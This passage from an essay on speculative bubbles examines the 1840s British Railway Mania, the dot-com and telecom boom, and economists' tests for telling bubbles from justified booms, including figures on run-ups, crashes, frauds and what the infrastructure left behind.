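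Those dividends did grow, from an average of 4.4% of the shares' face value in early 1843 to 7.3% in July 1847, but fell to 2.9% by the end of 1850. Campbell compared the prices of railway shares with those of the other companies in each of 417 weeks, allowing for differences in size and risk. He then repeated the comparison, also allowing for how dividends later changed.

| Dividend changes taken into account | Weeks in which railways looked overpriced |
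|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| Next two years | 0 |
| Next six years | 41 |

Investors seem to have priced the shares as if they could see about two years ahead. Campbell calls this *myopic rationality*, meaning that they acted sensibly on expectations that were accurate only in the short run. They had some excuse for not seeing further, since most railways had paid dividends only since 1840, and the first reports of the potato blight that helped to end the prosperity appeared in September 1845, after prices had peaked. The railway press also contradicted *The Times*, telling readers in October 1845 that the fall in prices was a chance to buy.

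Campbell's test compares about 40 companies a week, so its estimates are rough. For August 1845, before any allowance for growth, they imply that investors paid about 45% more for a railway share than for another share with the same dividend, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 105%. The test can therefore miss a good deal of overpricing. It also uses what happened to dividends as a measure of what investors expected, and some investors may have been far more hopeful.

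The main problem with the test is that it covers companies already paying dividends, while much of the money went into new lines. These took years to build, so a buyer who looked only two years ahead would have seen no income. Campbell found that investors valued the new companies less highly than the established ones, relative to the money put into them. Investors could therefore tell the two apart, but they may still have overvalued both. They probably judged the new lines by the rising dividends of the old ones, which proved a poor guide. By 1849 the parts of Hudson's York and North Midland Railway that dated from before the Mania were earning 7.0%, while those authorised in 1845 earned 0.6%.

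Campbell and Odlyzko disagree less than they seem to, because their strongest evidence concerns different dates. Odlyzko accepts that his argument about demand becomes conclusive only in mid-1846, a year after share prices peaked. At the peak, Parliament had not yet approved the 4,538 miles of new line it approved in 1846, and Lardner had not published his calculation. Campbell explains well why prices rose until 1845. He does less to explain why so many investors still supported new lines in 1846, when the information was public and the arithmetic simple.

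Prices may also fall after a boom even if investors made no mistakes. As an economy comes to depend on a new technology, investors can no longer spread the risk by owning other assets, so they demand a higher return and pay less for the shares. Campbell and Turner (2010), in *'The Greatest Bubble in History'*, tested this explanation on daily railway share prices and found little evidence for it.

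### Did investors refuse to see?

Odlyzko calls the Mania a "collective hallucination", which describes the behaviour but doesn't explain it. In 2013 Roland Bénabou, an economist at Princeton, published a model that offers a mechanism. People in the model care about how they feel about the future as well as how it turns out. They can face bad news or explain it away. Explaining it away brings peace of mind now but leads to worse decisions later. Bénabou's main result is that this denial is contagious when it harms other people.

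Suppose Harriet owns shares in an established railway when she reads that there will be too few passengers. If she ignores the news, she will waste £150 on an extension to the line. If she believes it, she will spend years worrying about her losses, and she would pay a sum equal to a third of the expected loss to avoid the worry.

If other investors face the news and stop building, Harriet's line keeps most of its traffic and she expects to lose £300. Avoiding the worry is worth £100 to her, less than the £150 she would waste by ignoring the news, so she faces it too. If the others keep building competing lines, she expects to lose £600. Avoiding the worry is then worth £200, more than the £150, so she prefers to ignore the news. The same news can therefore lead investors to face it or ignore it, depending on what each thinks the others are doing.

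Railway shareholders were in a position similar to Harriet's, since new lines took traffic from old ones and owners still owed instalments on their shares. But they could sell on any trading day, and a buyer who owned no railway shares had nothing to dread. Such buyers should have been willing to read Lardner calmly and offer less. Prices did fall, but took more than three years to fall fully.

The American writers who understood Lardner's point fit the model, because they were less likely to own British railway shares. But railways quite often went bankrupt in America, which may also have made his conclusion easier to believe. One episode is not enough to separate the two explanations.

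Denial does not easily explain why the critics also made mistakes. *The Times* reprinted much material that might embarrass the promoters, and its editors had good reason to welcome proof that the lines would be unprofitable, yet they misjudged Lardner's survey. Wilson and Morrison also wanted to restrain the boom, but neither used the argument that would have appealed most to shareholders' self-interest. The critics, like the investors, had seen the railways of the 1830s open late, cost twice the estimates and still make money, and that experience explains the mistakes of both groups.

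## Can a bubble be told from a justified boom while it is under way?

Warnings that British railway shares were overpriced proved right in 1845, after similar warnings in the mid-1830s had proved wrong. Eugene Fama, who objects to the word "bubble" because it implies a predictable fall, doubts that anyone can reliably tell two such cases apart in advance. In 2016 he asked for a systematic way to identify bubbles before they end, and said that every test so far had failed. Histories of famous bubbles do not refute him, because historians mostly write about steep price rises that ended in a crash.

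### Forty steep rises

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, tried to answer Fama by looking first at price rises. They sorted American companies into 48 industries and looked for every *run-up* between 1928 and 2012, defined as a rise of at least 100% in an industry's shares over two years that also beat the whole market by at least 100 percentage points. They left out industries with fewer than ten companies and those that were merely recovering from a slump. They defined a *crash* as a fall of 40% or more that began within the next two years.

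They found 40 run-ups, of which 21 crashed and 19 did not. Fama was right on average, since the 40 industries did as well as the market over the following two years, although the market itself earned nothing on average over that time. But the industries that crashed lost 42% over the two years, while the others gained 46%.

The odds of a crash rose with the size of the run-up.

| Rise over two years, beyond the market's | American run-ups | Crashed | Gained 40% or more beyond safe interest | Crashed, other countries |
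|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any industry at any time | – | 14% | – | 24% |
| At least 50% | 168 | 20% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 75% | 77 | 36% | 14% | 42% |
| At least 100% | 40 | 53% | 18% | 50% |
| At least 125% | 21 | 76% | 10% | 53% |
| At least 150% | 15 | 80% | 13% | 67% |

Wider price swings alone don't explain why industries crashed more often after a run-up. Wider swings should also have made large gains more common, but large gains became slightly rarer. Industries with a run-up also crashed more often than other industries whose prices had been equally volatile.

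The foreign figures cover 31 countries from 1987 onwards. They are a useful check but not an independent one, because many of the foreign run-ups were part of the same worldwide booms as the American ones.

### Being right too early

In the 21 cases that ended in a crash, prices first rose by another 30% on average over about six months, and in some cases by far more. The table shows what happened to someone who bought when the run-up reached 100% and held.

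| Industry and date of run-up | Return after one year | Return after two years | Crash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, August 1978 | +23% | +128% | No |
| Software, October 1992 | +16% | +42% | No |
| Software, March 1999 | +54% | −36% | Yes |
| Computer hardware, March 1999 | +103% | −32% | Yes |
| Precious metals, December 1979 | +65% | +9% | Yes |

A sceptic who warned of a crash at each run-up in software shares would have been wrong twice, and the third warning would have looked wrong for a year before it came true. Aircraft shares had four run-ups between 1939 and 1976, and none was followed by a crash within two years. Precious metal shares did crash, by 48%, but they had first doubled from their price at the time of the warning, so someone who bought then was still ahead two years later.

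Nine of the 21 crashes began within three months, and buyers in those industries lost an average of 41% in the first year. In the other twelve, buyers were up 22% on average after one year but down 37% on their original investment after two. Fund managers who bet against such a rise can lose their clients in that first year, as Julian Robertson did.

### Which run-ups crashed

Greenwood and colleagues then asked whether anything visible at the time separated the 21 that crashed from the 19 that did not. One difference was that prices had risen more suddenly in the group that crashed. On average, shares that started at 100 stood at about 150 after one year in both groups. After two years they stood at about 272 in the group that went on to crash and 241 in the other.

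The daily price swings of the industries that crashed had also grown over the previous year relative to those of other industries. Their newer companies had risen more than their older ones. About 34% of their companies had recently gone public or issued a lot of new shares, compared with 22% in the other group. The stock market as a whole was also more expensive.

Heavy trading and fast sales growth, two signs that people often cite, were common both to run-ups that crashed and to those that did not, so fast sales growth was no evidence that a run-up was safe. The average age of companies was not a consistent sign either. In the United States, the industries that crashed had older companies than those that did not, while in other countries they had younger ones.

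If all eleven features were useless and unrelated to one another, there would still be a 43% chance that at least one passed the usual statistical test by luck. Under the strictest correction for this, only the suddenness of the rise clearly passes in the American data. Six features pass under a looser correction, which allows for about one false finding in ten.

No correction can make up for the shortage of cases. Of the 15 steepest run-ups, 12 ended in a crash. Even if those 15 were independent, that record would be compatible with a true chance of a crash anywhere from about 55% to 93%. But the cases overlap heavily. Four of the 21 crashes came from the boom of 1928–29 and five from the run-ups of 1999–2000, and by date the 21 fall into only about eight groups. Many of the industries, including tobacco, restaurants and textiles, were not new technologies. The researchers say that their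 thresholds were somewhat arbitrary and that readers should treat the results with caution.

They still think they have met Fama's challenge, because some of the features predicted poor returns as well as crashes. An investor who sold an industry's shares when these features appeared would have done better over two years, though not over one. Moving the money into safe government debt would have worked best, because the rest of the market tended to fall as well. But the investor would have had to know in advance which features to trust, and the researchers learned that from the same history they tested it on.

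### Technologies without a bubble

Share prices leave out much of what people could see at the time, such as who was buying and what they had heard. In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), Goldfarb and Kirsch looked at 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970. They took these from lists that economists had drawn up to study long waves of growth, so the lists included important technologies that had never attracted speculators. Most studies of bubbles leave such technologies out.

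Share prices rose and fell steeply for some of the technologies. A share in the Radio Corporation of America cost $43 in January 1926, $568 in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. Television and the telephone had milder rises and falls. Insulin, the laser and polyester had none, although insulin saved the lives of many children.

Goldfarb and Kirsch name four things that make a bubble more likely. The first is uncertainty about who will profit. In the early 1920s nobody knew whether the money in radio would come from making sets, making transmitters or broadcasting, so investors could find a reason to buy all three. The second is *pure plays*, companies devoted to the one technology, because without them the public has no way to bet on it. The third is a compelling story about the technology, often with a single event that draws wide attention to it. Charles Lindbergh flew the Atlantic in 1927,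 and 127 airline and aircraft companies then sold shares to the public. The fourth is a supply of novice investors, who tend not to realise how uncertain the technology's future is.

Their best illustration is arc lighting, an early form of electric street lamp, because it had a bubble in one place but not in another. In April 1879 Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland, Ohio, with twelve lamps. His company's investors were mostly wealthy locals who knew him, and they rarely traded their shares. Perhaps forty dubious lighting companies tried to raise money in the city, but there is little sign that they got much.

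London's stock exchange charged low commissions, listed small companies and gave buyers up to two weeks to pay. In the first five months of 1882, electrical companies with a combined £9 million of authorised capital registered in Britain. That May, the shares of the company selling Brush's system in Britain lost £600,000 of their value in three days. This is only one comparison, and Cleveland and London differed in other ways, but it suggests that easy access for small investors matters as much as excitement about the invention.

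### How much the answer depends on hindsight

Goldfarb and Kirsch knew how each technology had turned out when they judged whether it had a compelling story. Their use of newspapers from the time helps, but a researcher who knows that radio shares crashed will probably find it easier to see a compelling story in the coverage. Hindsight is less likely to bias their estimates of the number of novice investors, which they made for whole periods from evidence such as how many households owned shares and how many months an average worker had to work to buy a share.

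Another difficulty is that bubbles, as they define them, always come with novices and stories. They call any large rise and fall in prices a "boom and bust", and call it a "bubble" only if they could identify the stories behind it and many novices had entered the market. It is more useful to ask whether the four factors separate the technologies that had a boom and bust from those that did not, since a boom and bust can be identified from share prices alone.

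After settling on the four factors, Goldfarb and Kirsch also tried their model on 30 more recent technologies, including the internet and the liquid crystal display. This guards against choosing factors to fit the cases, although they already knew what had happened to the internet. They also report that some technologies had everything the model required and no bubble followed, and they claim only that the factors raise the odds of a bubble.

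The early telephone shows how hard the sorting can be even a century later. In 1879 investors would pay only $50 for shares in Alexander Graham Bell's company with a face value of $100. Then the telegraph giant Western Union agreed to stay out of the telephone business, and within months the last batch sold for $600. Goldfarb and Kirsch could not establish whether the buyers were speculating or sensibly responding to good news. They rebuilt the later share prices from old Boston newspapers:

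| Date | Price of a Bell share |
|---|---|
| October 1881 | $145 |
| March 1883 | $296 |
| Summer 1884 | $150 |
| 1887 to late 1889, after the Supreme Court upheld Bell's patents | $200–230 |

The price doubled in 17 months and then halved in little more than a year, close to what Greenwood and colleagues count as a run-up and a crash. But a lawsuit over the patents was still undecided, and the company went on to dominate the American telephone industry for about a century. An investor who paid $296 may have been foolish, or may have made a reasonable bet on the lawsuit and had to wait. Goldfarb and Kirsch write that both kinds of investor "look the same in hindsight".

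### A rise and fall without foolish investors

Some economists think that a price can rise and collapse even if nobody makes a mistake. The best-known model of this kind is in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009). In it, a new technology appears, and nobody knows how much it will raise productivity. A few small companies try it, and everyone learns from their results. If the results are good enough, the whole economy adopts the technology, though adoption is expensive and cannot be undone.

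While only a few companies use a new technology, investors can spread the risk that it disappoints. If it does, they lose a little on those shares, and their jobs and other shares are unaffected. Once the whole economy depends on it, a disappointment would hurt everything they own at the same time, so they demand a higher return for bearing the risk. The value of a share is income / (required return − growth), so a higher required return lowers the value if income and growth are unchanged.

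| | Income next year | Expected growth | Required return | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The technology is new | 5 | 4% | 9% | 100 |
| Early results are good | 5 | 6.5% | 9% | 200 |
| Everyone is about to adopt it | 5 | 7% | 11% | 125 |

The price doubles and then falls by more than a third, although the news about the technology was good throughout.

Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories with this model, and the economy adopted the technology in only about 2% of them. In those histories share valuations rose and then fell on average, while in the others they drifted gently downwards. Investors never expected to lose money, because they did not know which history they were in. A historian who looks back only at the technologies that changed the world is choosing from the 2%, and so will repeatedly see what looks like a bubble.

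Pástor and Veronesi found that the internet boom and the early American railways fitted the model. Between 1997 and 2002, for example, the volatility of the Nasdaq index tripled and that of older companies' shares doubled, as the model predicts when a new technology becomes a risk for everyone. But prices also swing more when an ordinary bubble collapses, so this evidence fits both explanations. Campbell and Turner found little support for the model in British railway share prices.

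### Telling learning from overexcitement

The two explanations differ on why prices fall. In Pástor and Veronesi's model, good news about the technology causes the fall, so share prices should drop while expected profits are still rising. If investors had been too hopeful, prices should drop as profits disappoint. Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, found that profits and profit forecasts fell along with prices in the dot-com crash. They also note that AI companies' profits have so far risen together with their share prices.

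Gutierrez and Ready also found a problem in Pástor and Veronesi's model. Its collapse in prices depends on the economy having a single chance to adopt the technology, on a date fixed in advance. Just before that date, a little good news can shift expectations from no adoption to immediate adoption, and the return investors require jumps. When Gutierrez and Ready let adoption happen at any time, each piece of good news brought the expected date only slightly closer, so the required return rose gradually and share prices kept climbing. Pástor and Veronesi had looked at this version too, but they reported the ratio of share prices to companies' assets, which falls when assets grow faster than prices, even if prices never fall. Some extreme assumptions can still produce a collapse, but Gutierrez and Ready consider them implausible.

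This weakens one rational explanation of the dot-com boom but does not show that investors were irrational. Gutierrez and Ready point to a 2006 paper in which Pástor and Veronesi argued that uncertainty about growth is enough to make a price high. Suppose an asset will pay 5 next year, investors require a 9% annual return, and the payments will then grow forever at either 2% or 8% a year, with equal chances. The asset is worth 71 at 2% growth and 500 at 8%, so a fair price today is about 286. If it were certain to grow at 5%, the average of the two rates, it would be worth only 125. When investors learn the true rate, the price is equally likely to rise or fall by 75%, so a crash would not show that paying 286 was foolish.

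About half of the 40 run-ups crashed, but the gains on the rest made up for it, so buyers did about as well as the market. Greenwood and colleagues therefore accept that the crash odds they found do not by themselves prove that the prices were wrong. Industries that had risen by 125% or more did worse, lagging the market by 10 to 14 percentage points over the next two years, but there were so few of them that the gap could be due to chance.

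Better evidence of overexcitement would be a rule, published in advance, that kept picking out industries whose shares then earned less than safe government debt. Investors who had priced the risks correctly would not accept such returns. The warning signs that Greenwood and colleagues found might provide such a rule, but only future run-ups can test them. Meanwhile, a sceptic can work out how much customers would have to spend to justify the investment, as Dionysius Lardner did for the railways in 1846. If no plausible market is that large, the price is too high however the technology turns out.

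### What a sceptic can fairly claim

When an industry's shares have doubled in two years and beaten the market by 100 percentage points, the chance of a 40% fall beginning within the next two years is about one in two, compared with the usual one in seven or so. The odds are higher if the rise has been steeper or more sudden, or if many companies are selling new shares. But a sceptic can't predict when the fall will come, and has no good grounds for telling people that they will do worse than the market if they buy today.

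Waiting until the odds are clearer also has a drawback. Shares gain another 25% as a run-up goes from 100% to 150%, and by the time a sceptic who waited speaks up, her listeners have either bought at the lower price or missed the chance.

A warning is hard to judge if it gives no numbers or deadline. When Netscape, which then made the most widely used web browser, sold shares to the public in 1995, the New York Times called the buyers "juvenile". According to the magazine Financial History (2021), investors who bought at the end of the first day earned 35% a year until AOL acquired the company in 1999. Robert Shiller warned about American share prices in December 1996, and they doubled before they fell. Even at their lowest point, in 2003, they were higher than when he gave the warning, as Greenwood and colleagues noted in a 2017 draft of their paper.

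A warning with a deadline also becomes less useful as time passes. Of the 21 crashes, 17 had begun within a year of the run-up. Of the 23 industries in which no crash had started by then, only four crashed within the original two years. A sceptic who repeats the warning a year later therefore has a much weaker case, unless prices have since risen enough to justify a new warning.

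## How are booms judged once they are over?

In October 2002, when the Nasdaq had fallen 78% from its peak, the dot-com boom looked like an expensive mistake. By 2015 the index had regained that peak, and many people were crediting the boom with paying for the modern internet. In 2002 people were judging the boom by how much investors had lost and who had lied to them, but by 2015 they were judging it by what the investors' money had built.

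### Hudson, Ebbers and the hunt for culprits

After a crash, the public usually looks for fraud and usually finds some. George Hudson, the "Railway King" of the 1840s, was a member of Parliament and ran four of Britain's largest railway companies. *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) describes how Hudson paid dividends to existing shareholders with money from new ones, and had companies he controlled buy his shares at above the market price. After he was exposed in 1849, he avoided arrest for debt only because the law protected members while the House of Commons was sitting, and he eventually fled to France.

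In *The Railway Mania*, Odlyzko (2012) accepts that Hudson was a fraud but argues that fraud did not cause the losses. He thinks Hudson was a scapegoat who let the public avoid thinking about its own mistakes. New lines cost more and earned less than forecast even where nobody was stealing, and the East Anglian Railway was an extreme case of this.

| | Plans given to Parliament | Result |
|---|---|---|
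| Length | 87 miles | 68 miles by the end of 1848 |
| Cost | £764,400 | £1,247,382 |
| Yearly revenue | £93,074 | £46,694 in 1855 |

The promoters had forecast an annual profit of 7.7% on the line's cost. Even if the trains had cost nothing to run, the line would have earned only 3.7%. With honest accounts, shareholders would have learned of their losses sooner, but the line still would not have paid.

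Shareholders also approved some of the misleading accounts. Shares issued to build a branch usually received no dividend until the whole branch was open. Suppose a railway had 250 miles open, each earning 3% a year on its cost, and 100 of those miles belonged to a branch that was only partly open. The company could divide the profit from all 250 miles among the people who had paid for the other 150. They would receive 5% until the whole branch opened, and 3% afterwards. The shareholders of the Eastern Counties Railway openly agreed to an arrangement of this kind at a meeting in August 1847, on Hudson's recommendation.

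The dot-com boom's counterpart to Hudson was Bernie Ebbers, who ran WorldCom, the telephone company whose subsidiary started the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. WorldCom went bankrupt in July 2002, after its auditors found a fraud that eventually came to $11 billion. The company had rented capacity on other companies' lines, expecting more traffic than it got, and it recorded much of the rent as long-term investment. This overstated its profit, because a company that pays $100 in rent should subtract all of it from that year's profit, but if it records the payment as an investment that will last 20 years, it subtracts only $5 a year. In March 2005 a jury convicted Ebbers, and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

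The WorldCom fraud hid the results of a bad forecast but began too late to have caused it. Internet News' *Ebbers Found Guilty* reports that prosecutors dated the false entries from 2000 to 2002. The building boom was well advanced by 2000. Scott Sullivan, the finance chief who testified against Ebbers, blamed the company's decline largely on the collapse of the dot-com and telecom booms, telling the jury, "We didn't expect either."

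WorldCom's rivals had made similar mistakes. Converge Digest's *AT&T Ties WorldCom Fraud to Internet Traffic Myth* (2003) reports that AT&T told the court WorldCom's proposed settlement was far too lenient. As a competitor, AT&T stood to gain from a harsher settlement. Less than three years earlier, AT&T's own managers had been telling customers that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year.

Odlyzko (2005), in *Technobubbles*, compared Hudson with Ebbers while Ebbers was on trial. He concluded that both booms collapsed because people had overestimated demand, an error they could have foreseen. Public attention went mostly to the frauds, though he accepted that these had helped to inflate both bubbles.

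Prosecutors can prove that an accounting entry is false, but an honest, mistaken forecast is not a crime, and many of the people who judge a boom afterwards believed the forecast themselves. The reforms that follow therefore tend to target dishonesty. After WorldCom, according to the NZ Herald, Congress created a regulator for auditors and made companies show that they had adequate financial controls. These measures do not stop a company with accurate accounts from building a network that nobody needs.

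Calling a forecasting error a lie can also produce a new mistake. A researcher told PBS that the value of 14 telecom companies had risen from about $100 billion in 1996 to $1.4 trillion in 2000, then fallen to under $200 billion. He called this the "trillion-dollar fib" because investors had believed that data traffic was growing exponentially. Internet traffic was in fact growing exponentially, doubling every year, but the companies had been wrong about the rate.

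### Which doubters become famous

People also look for someone who saw the crash coming, and they don't always choose the doubter with the best argument. Arthur Smith became famous for an 1848 pamphlet claiming that railways made no profits and paid every dividend out of new investors' money. He was wrong, since the main lines were still paying dividends, though smaller ones, when investment had almost stopped by the early 1850s. Richard Cort had made the same claim in the 1830s, just before those railways became profitable. He kept quiet during the 1840s boom, then published a pamphlet in 1849 saying that Hudson's exposure had vindicated him.

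Dionysius Lardner got little credit for his much better calculation of how much the public would have to spend on railways. Popular writers still mock him for doubting that steamships could cross the Atlantic. *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual* (Odlyzko, 2016) suggests that he relied on outdated figures for the efficiency of steam engines.

Odlyzko was one of the doubters rediscovered after the dot-com crash. CNN Money (2002) quoted him blaming the telecom bubble on the traffic myth and on executives such as Ebbers who spread it. The article also reported that he was optimistic about telecommunications. He said traffic was still growing, but technology was improving so quickly that companies found it hard to earn more from the traffic.

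### The dot-com boom, then and now

How the dot-com boom looks depends on which shares you choose and when you check them.

| | Fall from peak to lowest point | Year it regained its peak |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 94% | 2009 |
| Nasdaq index | 78% | 2015 |
| Cisco, which made network equipment | 89% | 2025 |

Amazon's shares fell furthest and recovered first. Someone who bought them on the worst day in December 1999 and held them until the end of 2024 earned about 16% a year. Cisco's sales roughly tripled over 25 years, but its shares only just got back to where they started. Investors in Cisco were right that the internet would need a great deal of its equipment, but they paid too much for the shares.

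The failed online retailers are also judged differently now. Pets.com closed in November 2000, nine months after selling shares to the public, and the grocer Webvan went bankrupt the following July. For years people cited both as proof that some things would never sell online. By 2023 another company, Chewy, was selling $11 billion of pet supplies a year online.

Webvan planned to build automated warehouses in more than twenty cities before it had shown that one could make money. *Lessons of the Last Bubble*, an article in strategy+business, compares it with FreshDirect, a New York grocer that spent years refining its methods at a single site in Queens and had recently become profitable when the article appeared. The comparison uses only one success and one failure, but it suggests that Webvan's idea was sounder than its timetable.

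Failure was also less common than the famous cases suggest. Goldfarb and Kirsch, with David Miller, found in 2007 that nearly half of a sample of dot-com companies survived for five years, a rate at least as high as in other young industries. They suggested that investors who believed a company had to "get big fast" had put too much money into too few companies. If so, the boom may have produced too little experimentation.

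The surplus fibre became useful too, but slowly. By the end of 2001, potential capacity on American long-distance routes had outgrown demand about 125-fold in four years. If demand had then doubled every year, it would have taken about seven more years to catch up. At a required return of 9%, income that arrives seven years late is worth only 55% as much as income that arrives on time. Many of the builders went bankrupt long before demand could have caught up, and others bought their networks cheaply. Low prices probably helped services that send a lot of data, such as YouTube, which started in 2005.

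### The people who dismissed the internet

In February 1995 the astronomer Clifford Stoll wrote in Newsweek that "no online database will replace your daily newspaper". He also doubted online shopping, partly because the internet had no trustworthy way to send money and no salespeople. Stoll knew the internet well. He had been online for two decades and had written a bestseller about tracking down a hacker. His complaints about the internet of 1995 were mostly fair. For example, when he searched for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar, he got hundreds of files and spent a quarter of an hour sorting through them. But he treated the faults as permanent, and engineers fixed many of them within a few years. In 2010 he called the article a "howler".

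The economist Paul Krugman made a similar mistake in the magazine Red Herring in 1998. He predicted that the internet's growth would slow drastically because most people have nothing to say to each other, and that by 2005 its effect on the economy would prove no greater than the fax machine's. The number of people online rose from about 190 million in 1998 to about a billion in 2005.

Stoll and Krugman doubted the technology rather than the share prices, so the crash was not evidence for their view, although it may have seemed to be in 2002. The change they doubted also came more slowly than enthusiasts expected. Online sales were about 2.4% of American retail sales in 2005 and took until 2024 to reach 16%. Someone who predicted in 1999 that online shopping would take a generation to become ordinary would have been more accurate than Stoll, Krugman or the founders of Webvan.

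### Can a bubble be useful?

Some economists and investors think that bubbles do good even when investors lose their money. Their simplest argument is that inventors and their backers collect only a small part of what an invention is worth. The economist William Nordhaus, whom Harford cites, estimated that American companies kept 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, with most of the rest going to consumers. Suppose a project costs 100 and will produce benefits worth 2,000. At 3.7%, the investors receive 74 and lose 26, while everyone else gains 1,926. A careful investor would refuse to fund the project even though the public would benefit, but an over-optimistic investor might fund it.

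The figure is an average over the whole economy, though, so we can infer little from it about any particular project. The first railway between two towns may be worth far more to passengers than to its owners, while a third on the same route adds little for anybody.

Bubbles may also help companies to coordinate. Suppose one company could build a network, another the devices that use it and a third the services that run on it. Each must spend 10, and earns 25 only if the other two also build. If each company thinks the others are 50% likely to build, the chance that both will is 25%, so building would bring in 6.25 on average and nobody builds. If excitement raises the 50% to 90%, the chance becomes 81% and the average income is about 20, so all three build and make a profit. *Boom* (2024), a book by the investment writer Byrne Hobart and the researcher Tobias Huber, makes this coordination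 its main defence of bubbles.

The argument works when companies' projects depend on one another. When they compete, as in the race to build networks, the same optimism leads everyone to spend too much. Hobart and Huber's examples include the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo moon programme. Governments paid for both, and investors could not buy shares in either. The two projects are good evidence that shared conviction can speed up a technology, but weaker evidence that this requires financial speculation.

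In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez identifies five technological revolutions since 1771, each lasting 50 to 60 years. In her theory, each begins with an *installation* period, when investors looking for quick profits pay for experiments and infrastructure, and their enthusiasm ends in a bubble and a crash. Governments then reform finance and other institutions. In the *deployment* period that follows, established businesses spread the technology through the whole economy, and more people share in the benefits.

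Perez's theory would explain why the verdict on a boom improves with time, since the benefits come mostly after the crash. But it rests on five cases, which she arranged knowing how they had turned out. Britain's railways fit it only roughly. They had a boom in the 1840s, where Perez puts the frenzy, but also one in the 1830s that eventually paid its investors and one in the 1860s, when she thinks the technology had already matured. Odlyzko complains that almost all writers on long cycles ignore or misdescribe the 1830s boom. The theory is also hard to refute, because Perez does not specify how long after a crash the good years should begin.

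William Janeway, a venture capitalist and economist, is more selective. In *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* (2012), he argues that nobody can calculate the return on a truly new technology, so it needs backers who are not counting on one. Historically these have been governments, which want a result such as a better weapon, and speculators, who hope to sell their shares to somebody else. He thinks a bubble does least harm when people buy shares with their own money and the spending leaves something useful behind, and most when banks lend heavily against assets such as houses. The historian William Quinn makes a similar point to Harford about the 1840s, when banks largely stayed out of railway shares and the crash did limited damage to the rest of the economy.

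### Do booms pay for better ideas?

Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf tested part of the argument in *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (2013). They compared American start-ups that first received venture capital in hot markets, when investors were funding many companies, with those first funded in quieter times. The companies funded in hot markets were more likely to go bankrupt. But those that went public were worth more on their first day of trading, held more patents, and had patents that later inventors cited more often.

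One explanation is that start-ups raise money in stages. An investor who funds the first stage of a strange idea will lose everything if nobody funds the second, however well the first goes. That risk is smaller when money is plentiful, so investors can fund stranger ideas.

Suppose 30 of every 100 start-ups succeed in a quiet year and are worth $100 million each, while in a boom 20 of every 100 succeed and are worth $160 million each. The boom companies are worth more in total, $3.2 billion against $3 billion, even though ten more of them failed. Investors could still do worse in the boom because they pay more for their stakes. The study measures how companies turned out but does not count the effort wasted on those that failed.

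In *Does Innovation Cause Stock Market Runups?* (2008), Tom Nicholas studied American companies' patents from 1910 to 1939. In the 1920s investors valued patents much more highly than before, and they favoured companies whose patents later proved influential. The 1929 crash did not lower the value of patents relative to factories and equipment. Investors therefore seem to have had some ability to recognise good inventions during the boom, even if they overpaid for companies of every kind. But this ability did not bring them higher returns for most of the 1930s, when shares in high-technology companies did no better than others.

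### What Britain got for its money

Early judgements of Britain's railways were too pessimistic about traffic. In September 1849, with railway shares near their lowest, *The Times* surprised its readers by advising shareholders not to sell, because traffic would nearly double by 1875. Robert Lucas Nash, the analyst who had exposed the weakness of several companies' accounts, called such estimates "visionary", but revenue doubled by 1857. In 1855 *The Economist* called the railways an honour to the country as engineering, but said that "commercially, they are great failures". Traffic was growing fast, but not fast enough to give a good return on the amount people had invested.

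According to Odlyzko's *The railway mania of the 1860s* (2022) and his comments to Harford, the three railway booms had different results for investors and for the public.

| Boom | Investors | The public |
|---|---|---|
| 1830s | Good returns for those who waited | A productive network |
| 1840s | Heavy losses | A very useful but inefficient network |
| 1860s | "A disaster" | About as many new miles as the 1840s, possibly not worth the losses |

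The economic historian Gary Hawke estimated in 1970 that moving the traffic of 1865 without railways would have cost England and Wales roughly 6% to 11% of their national income. That figure measures the value of having railways, but measuring the value of the boom would require knowing which lines companies would have built without it, and when.

Suppose a line is worth 10 a year to the public and would have cost 75 to build well. A boom gets it built five years sooner but wastefully, for 100. The public gains five years of use, worth 50, and the country pays 25 in waste and about 12 in interest on money it spent early, which leaves a net gain of about 13. But if the line is worth only 7 a year, the five years are worth 35 and the boom causes a net loss of about 2. The line's yearly value is unknown, and a small change in it can reverse the answer.

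Britain's railway building was wasteful. The economist Mark Casson designed an alternative network for Britain as it was in 1914 and concluded that 13,000 miles of line could have done the work of the 20,000 that existed. His version would have cost about 25% less to build, a saving of around 15% of a year's national income. Railway experts of the 1850s made similar guesses. Odlyzko thinks much of the waste came from a belief that railways would mainly carry people between large cities, which led promoters to build "direct lines" that bypassed the towns in between. The promoters of the Manchester and Leeds Railway expected an average journey of 31 miles, but in 1843 the average was 14.

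Quinn told Harford that the boom was to blame, and that countries where governments planned the network did better. Odlyzko disagrees about Britain, because the people who would have planned the network there also wrongly favoured direct lines. Robert Peel, the prime minister, praised such lines and compared them with Roman roads. In 1852 the engineer John Hawkshaw told a meeting of the leading railway engineers that a government would have laid "rigid unbending straight lines", and nobody there seems to have objected. Odlyzko's argument applies only to Britain in the 1840s. Belgium's government had designed and built a unified network by the early 1840s without a boom, and it was the densest in the world for the country's size. Nobody has yet compared its efficiency with Britain's as carefully as Casson studied the British lines.

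During the American fibre boom, companies wasted about $100 billion on long-distance lines, although the slow part of most people's connection was the last stretch to their home. The same money could have paid for between a third and two thirds of the work of rebuilding the country's whole telephone system with fibre, based on estimates cited by Odlyzko of $150 billion to $300 billion.

Adding up investors' losses exaggerates the damage from a bust. American shares lost about $5 trillion between 2000 and 2002, but most of that was not waste. If Ann sells Ben a share for 100 and it falls to 20, Ben has lost 80, but Ann still has the 100. The country as a whole is poorer only by the work and materials that went into things nobody wanted. The losses still harm the people who bear them. Charlotte Brontë wrote in 1849 that the railways had left very many people "deprived almost of their daily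 bread", and the passengers who later benefited from the trains did not compensate them.

### The booms people remember

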